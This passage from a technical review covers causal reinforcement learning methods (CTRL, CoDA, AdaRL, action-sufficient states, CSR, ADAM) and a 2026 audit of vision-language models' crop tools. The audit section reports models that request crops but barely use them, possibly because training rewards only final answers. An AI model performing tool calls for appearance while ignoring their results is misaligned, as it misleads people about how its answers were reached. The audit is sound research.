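Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has two or more dimensions, the data can't determine the counterfactuals without further assumptions. For example, if the noise consists of two independent standard normal variables, plotting one against the other gives a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Given one model that fits the data, a second could be identical under treatment A but rotate the noise by 90 degrees before applying treatment B. Both models would then predict the same distribution of outcomes for each treatment. But a patient whose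 noise was (1, 0) under A would have the same noise under B in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. The models can therefore give different counterfactuals for that patient, and more data can't show which is right, even with no hidden confounder.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also give a way to measure how much this matters in practice. They train a second model to fit the data as well as the first while making its counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. In a one-dimensional example that met the theorem's conditions, any difference between the models' counterfactuals made the fit worse. In a two-dimensional example, the models' counterfactuals could differ from each other about as much as the counterfactual outcomes differed from the real ones before the fit got worse. A similar check on CTRL's sepsis model would show how much its generated patients depend on arbitrary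 features of training.

One workaround is to give each state variable its own noise term and apply the quantile rule to each variable separately. This assumes that a patient who ranks high on a variable under one treatment would rank equally high under another, which may be false if several disturbances affect the same variable.

### Does the recovered noise help?

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper states that Q-learning on the augmented data converges to the true optimal Q-values. The proof applies the standard convergence result for Q-learning, since the generated steps follow the environment's transition probabilities. But the theorem assumes these probabilities are known, and someone who knew them and the rewards could work out the best policy without any records. CTRL has to estimate them, from as few as 1,000 steps in CartPole. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, but CartPole's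 states are continuous.

The proof also raises the question of whether a general policy needs counterfactuals at all. If the model is correct and the noise is independent of the state and action, noise values recovered from many records have the same distribution as fresh random ones. Ordinary simulation with fresh noise would then produce equally good training data on average. Recovered noise could still help when the model is faulty or the sample is small. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary models implicitly assume a fixed noise distribution, often a normal one, while counterfactual methods use the data to infer what the noise was.

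The CartPole experiments can't show whether CTRL's lead over the simpler models comes from reusing recovered noise or from using a GAN, which can represent more complicated distributions. Running the same trained generator with fresh noise would separate the two explanations, but Lu and colleagues report no such test.

In their survey, Deng and colleagues place CTRL among methods that use data augmentation to learn from fewer samples. They label it "online", although it was trained without any exploration.

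### Later methods

ACAMDA (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds the step of inferring which variables at one moment affect which variables at the next, and then generates counterfactual data from that structure. It uses small datasets that needn't come from experts. According to the project page, *Counterfactual-based Data Augmentation for Control*, the model has a separate network for each variable in the next state and was tested on synthetic data, control tasks and inventory management. ACAMDA did about as well as leading model-based methods when the test conditions matched the training conditions, and clearly better when they were new. This advantage is narrower than the one reported for CTRL, which beat its rivals in the conditions it was trained on.

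*Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to copying an expert. The method generates new states and predicts what the expert would have done in them. To identify the noise, it needs an additional recorded variable, such as a time index or a class label.

In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) generate counterfactual data without estimating noise. On a billiard table, two balls that are far apart move independently, so one ball's motion in one record can be combined with the other ball's motion in a different record. Their method, CoDA, learns which parts of a scene are affecting each other, swaps independent parts between records, and checks that they are still independent in the new combination. With $n$ records and $m$ independent parts, there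 are up to $n^m$ combinations.

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of the video game Pong, where the independent parts are the two paddles and the ball. The table gives the success rate after training on real data alone, with an equal amount of data from a learned model, and with an equal amount from CoDA:

| Real records | Real data only | With model data | With CoDA data |
|---|---|---|---|
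| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 85.0% |

In a separate task with bouncing objects, they used one network in two ways. It helped when it only identified which objects were interacting, but did poorly when it generated the next states itself. This suggests that errors in generated states can cancel the benefit of more data. The CTRL experiments don't include this sort of comparison.

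Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, swap only the objects that the agent's action isn't affecting. If a robot has only seen a cabinet opened while the microwave was open, swapping in a closed microwave teaches it that the two are unrelated. They assume that objects rarely affect one another, and they skip CoDA's final check, accepting that a few combinations will be impossible.

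Neither swapping method replaces CTRL in medicine. A patient's heart rate and blood pressure affect each other constantly, so there may be no independent parts to swap. Swapping also only reuses recorded effects, so it can't estimate what a different dose would have done to the same patient.

### More than one answer

CTRL treats the noise as a fixed fact about what happened to the patient that day. Gong, Lu and Zhang drop this assumption in *Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024). They imagine a student of average ability who gets an exceptionally high mark through luck, and ask what mark the student would get by retaking the test under identical conditions. Under the usual rule, the student would get the same high mark, because the noise is the same. They find an average mark more reasonable, and propose keeping only the distribution of the student's marks the same.

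Their models give the same results as ordinary structural causal models for observations and interventions, and generally differ only for counterfactuals. The change is useful for their main example, an online platform deciding which users should get a coupon, because a user who bought something once with a coupon might not do so again. But it models another attempt, whereas CTRL estimates what would have happened in the original one. If an infection raised a patient's temperature on Tuesday, the patient would still have had the infection that day under a different dose. If the cause was a passing fluctuation that might have gone either way, fresh noise makes more sense, and CTRL's method loses its advantage over ordinary simulation.

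Another response is to report every answer that fits the data. Suppose that 60% of patients recover on treatment A and 80% on treatment B, and that a patient recovered on A. Between 40% and 60% of all patients would recover whichever treatment they received. The chance that this patient would also have recovered on B is therefore between two-thirds and one, and the recovery rates alone can't narrow that range.

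In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti calculate ranges of this kind for decisions over many steps with discrete states, where CTRL's theorem is of little use. Their ranges also allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. In their sepsis example, the best estimate implies that a different dose would have prevented a bad outcome, but other models that fit the data imply that the outcome would have happened anyway. Their algorithm looks for the fewest changes to the actions that would have led to a good outcome under every model that fits the data.

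Without further assumptions, the ranges often run from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, including that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. They use the method to explain past failures, not to produce training data, and a range is harder to train on than a single generated outcome. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a predictor that gives a single distribution even when several causal models fit the data, by averaging over them.

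## Choosing what a policy should depend on

CTRL's policies can use every variable in the records, including those that merely accompany reward, like the delivery robot's green lift doors. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying which variables a policy needs and which differences between environments should change what it does. Lu is the third of the paper's five authors.

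### How AdaRL works

The agent trains in several source environments, such as the same game under different gravities. It then has to perform in a target environment after seeing only a little data from it. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a latent-variable model to all the source environments together. The model includes hidden state variables, a graph of which variables affect which, and change factors, a few numbers that record how each environment differs from the others.
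2. Keep every state variable that affects the next reward, and every one that affects a kept variable at the next step. Keep every change factor that affects the reward or a kept state variable.
3. Train one policy on the kept variables and change factors, in all the source environments at once.
4. In the target environment, estimate the kept change factors from a few episodes and apply the policy without retraining it.

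In environment $k$, the equation for state variable $i$ is

$$s_{i,t} = f_i\big(c_i^{s} \odot s_{t-1},\; c_i^{a}\, a_{t-1},\; c_i^{\theta} \odot \theta_k,\; \epsilon_{i,t}\big)$$

The masks $c$ consist of zeros and ones, and a zero removes an input from the equation. Training penalises the ones, which favours graphs with few arrows. Only the change factor $\theta_k$ differs between environments, much as CTRL's personal factor differs between patients.

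Step 3 is reinforcement learning, and the other steps are model fitting and selection. The experiments used training data from random actions, so the data were not confounded.

### Rotation and noise in Pong

Huang and colleagues consider versions of Pong in which the screen is rotated or the image is noisy. On a rotated screen, a command that used to move the paddle up moves it diagonally, and the ball's path turns too, so the policy needs the angle. Noise makes the ball harder to see but doesn't affect where it goes, so the best move is the same. AdaRL therefore keeps the change factor for rotation and drops the one for noise.

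This treats rotation as a change in how the state evolves. One could just as reasonably say that the game is unchanged and only the image is rotated. The selection rule would then drop the angle from the policy's inputs, and the encoder, which estimates the state from the image, would have to correct for the rotation. The inputs a policy needs therefore depend partly on which hidden variables the model has learned.

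### When the selection is right

Huang and colleagues state that the kept variables are sufficient and minimal for learning the best policy. Their proof relies on two assumptions that connect the graph to the data. Under the Markov condition, whenever the graph implies that two variables are independent given some others, they are independent in the data. Under faithfulness, the data contain no other independences.

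The Markov condition can fail if the model leaves out a common cause. Suppose buildings with green doors also have smoother floors, and the model doesn't represent the floors. Door colour then predicts reward without affecting it. The learner may draw an arrow from colour to reward and let the policy depend on colour, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

Faithfulness fails when a variable's effects cancel exactly. On the ramps where a robot trained, a heavy load might increase reward at first by speeding up the descent, then reduce later reward by the same amount by wearing the brakes. Total future reward would look unrelated to the load, so a test based on it would exclude load from the policy's inputs. On a steeper ramp the effects might no longer cancel, and the policy would be unable to account for the load.

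"Minimal" is also too strong, even if both assumptions hold. The graph shows whether a variable affects reward, but not whether it affects which action is best. If old age lowered the chance of recovery by 10 points under every treatment, AdaRL would keep age, although the best treatment would be the same for everyone. (Knowing a patient's age would still help the learner predict rewards.)

The selection also requires the right graph. Huang and colleagues prove that the data determine the graph when the agent observes the state variables directly, but they have no such proof for images. Another of their theorems limits the error in new environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. One term in the limit is

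$$\sqrt{\frac{D + \log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of source environments, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $D$ is a penalty that is never negative. With five source environments and 95% confidence, this term alone is at least 0.81, so the theorem guarantees very little at the scale of the experiments.

### Results on CartPole and Pong

In CartPole, Huang and colleagues trained on gravities of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and tested on 15 and 55. They varied the cart's mass and the image noise in the same way. In Pong they varied rotation, colour, image size, noise and the reward function.

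When the agent observed CartPole's true state, the baselines were two meta-learning methods, CAVIA and PEARL. When it saw only images, they were PNN (which reuses networks from earlier tasks), PSM (which groups situations that call for similar behaviour) and a meta-learning form of Q-learning. The table gives average scores over 30 runs with 50 samples from the target environment. The CartPole rows are for observed states, and Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

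| Target environment | One policy, no adaptation | Best rival | AdaRL without the graph | AdaRL | Trained in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity 15 | 1,099 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| CartPole, gravity 55 | 205 | 435 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Pong, rotation within training range | 6.2 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| Pong, rotation outside it | 6.4 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
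| Pong, noise within training range | 5.5 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Pong, noise outside it | 6.0 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Across CartPole and Pong, AdaRL had a higher average than every rival in all 20 main comparisons at this sample size, though some of the leads, including the one at gravity 15, could be due to chance. With 20 samples, AdaRL still came first in every CartPole comparison, but with 10,000 a rival sometimes scored higher. On the heaviest cart, for example, PEARL scored 1,295 and AdaRL 1,264. The estimated change factor for gravity was close to a linear function of the true gravity, which suggests the model had captured the right quantity.

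In theory, noise requires no change of policy, yet the policy without adaptation did as badly on noisy images as on rotated ones. The best move may be the same, but the agent still has to locate the ball in the noisy image. AdaRL's encoder takes the change factors as inputs, so it can adjust how it processes the image even when the policy stays the same.

### Action-sufficient states

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, apply the same selection rule within a single environment. Huang and Lu share first authorship. Their main result restates the rule as a statistical test. A state variable belongs to the selected set $s^{\text{ASR}}$ exactly when

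$$s_{i,t} \not\perp R_{t+1} \mid a_{t-1},\, a_t,\, s^{\text{ASR}}_{t-1}$$

In words, the variable is still associated with total future reward $R_{t+1}$ after accounting for the last two actions and the previous values of the selected variables. Training therefore increases the information that the selected variables carry about future reward and reduces the information in the rest. The proof again assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness.

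Huang and colleagues show that, for linear models, the data can determine the state variables only up to a rotation. They don't show what the data can determine for other models. The rotation matters when selecting variables for a policy. Suppose one variable affects reward and another doesn't. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two mixed variables that both affect reward. The rotated model fits the data equally well, but the penalty on arrows favours the simpler, unrotated one.

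They tested the method on CarRacing, a driving game, using 10,000 episodes of random driving to fit the model. The method kept 21 of 32 state variables. With unrelated videos playing in the background, a policy trained on the selected variables scored 938, or 954 with additional training inside the learned model. Two established methods, DBC and Dreamer, scored 803 and 621. The lead over DBC is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that selection helps. The test without the videos gives better evidence, because the method did much worse there when the selection terms were removed.

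### When the new environment has new variables

AdaRL assumes that every environment has the same state variables and actions. A game level with a new kind of enemy breaks this assumption, because no value of an existing change factor can represent the enemy. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to such cases. Huang and Feng are among its authors, but Lu is not.

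Their method, CSR, first re-estimates only the change factors. If the model then predicts the new environment about as well as it predicted the original one, CSR reuses the old policy. Otherwise it adds state variables, searching for how many it needs, and trains the policy further. Finally, it removes variables with no role in the current task, but unlike AdaRL, it keeps those that affect only the image.

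Yang and colleagues compared the methods on a sequence of CartPole tasks with a maximum score of 500. AdaRL scored 468 after gravity and mass changed, 410 when patches of friction were added to the track, and 408 when new actions became available. CSR scored 500 each time. CSR also came first on five Atari games. On four of them, AdaRL scored slightly below Dreamer, which has no causal graph. The main limitation Yang and colleagues name is that CSR handles changes between tasks but not gradual changes over time. The search for new variables is also slow.

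### An agent that experiments in Minecraft

More recently, Lu has applied causal methods to agents built on language models. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, and the agent has to discover the chain without knowing what its actions do, because the program replaces the actions' names with letters.

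ADAM tries an action several times and records which items it uses up and produces. A language model, GPT-4-turbo, then guesses which items the action requires. To check the guess, ADAM removes one item at a time from its starting inventory and repeats the action. It deletes the arrow from crafting table to planks if it can still make planks without the table, and keeps the arrow from logs to planks if it can never make planks without logs. However, if either of two tools would work, removing them one at a time makes no difference, and ADAM would delete both arrows.

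The resulting graph had about 2 errors, compared with 32 for an empty graph and 4 to 6 for rival methods, even with some of ADAM's techniques added to them. ADAM found diamonds in all three trials, in 68 steps on average, while the best version of VOYAGER, an earlier agent, took 75 and succeeded in two of three. With three trials each, 68 steps against 75 is effectively a tie. Yu and Lu report a 2.2-fold speedup, but that compares VOYAGER with a version of ADAM that runs its experiments in parallel and took 34 steps. ADAM's advantage was clearer when they changed the crafting recipes so that the language model's prior knowledge was wrong, and only ADAM still reached diamonds.

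ADAM learns by acting, stores what it learns in a graph, and uses a prompted language model to choose its actions. No reward trains a policy, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The method also depends on being able to restart the game with any chosen inventory, and nothing equivalent is possible in a hospital.

### Do models use the images they ask for?

Some vision-language models can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), on which Lu is the last author, examines whether the enlarged image affects the answer. It tests six models on five benchmarks, with interventions at three levels.

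They first compared each model with and without the tool, which changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +21.3 percentage points. Next they replaced every crop a model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. On V*, a test of small visual details, DeepEyes scored 84% with the replacement crops and 83% with its own, so the content of its crops hardly mattered. Mini-o3 fell from 88% to 24%. Part of that drop came from Mini-o3 requesting new crops until it reached the limit on calls, but its accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers made it answer at the limit.

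The most precise test changed a single crop and kept everything before it the same. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's probabilities for the correct answer and the most likely wrong answer. For DeepEyes, a real crop widened the gap by 0.41 and a random crop by 0.36, so most of the benefit came from making the crop call at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop widened it by 0.20 and a random crop by 0.00. This counterfactual is easier to obtain than CTRL's because the researchers can rerun the model from the same point and don't have to infer any noise.

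They then sorted each model's attempts on V*. Attempts in which a crop helped and the model stopped in good time made up 8% to 45% of the total, depending on the model, and accounted for most of the accuracy gains. This is partly by construction, because the sorting uses the correct answer to decide whether a crop helped. The group labelled "Calling Without Looking" can also include attempts in which the model was misled by a crop rather than ignoring it. The single-crop results don't have these problems.

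Wang and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because a correct answer then earns the same reward whether or not the crop contributed. They leave this as a hypothesis because the audit involved no training, and testing it would take training runs that differ only in the reward. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates gains in a model's own ability from the effects of its tools. GAIR-NLP's project page reports that training mostly reduces the harm tools do and does little to help models use them to correct their own failures.

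### From causal models to trustworthy AI

Yu and Lu argue that opaque models and heavy reliance on prior knowledge make agents hard to interpret and poor at generalising, and that an explicit causal graph helps with both problems. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose that the safety and capability of advanced AI should improve at the same rate, which would give a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. They organise research towards this goal in three layers, modelled on Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Fine-tuning on approved answers belongs to the lowest layer, reinforcement learning from human feedback to the middle one, and world models and reflection on values to the highest. The layers follow Pearl only loosely, since his levels classify causal questions and the paper uses them to classify safety techniques. The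 paper cites three of Lu's 2024 papers on language and vision models, but neither uses nor cites the 2018 method, CTRL, AdaRL or action-sufficient states.
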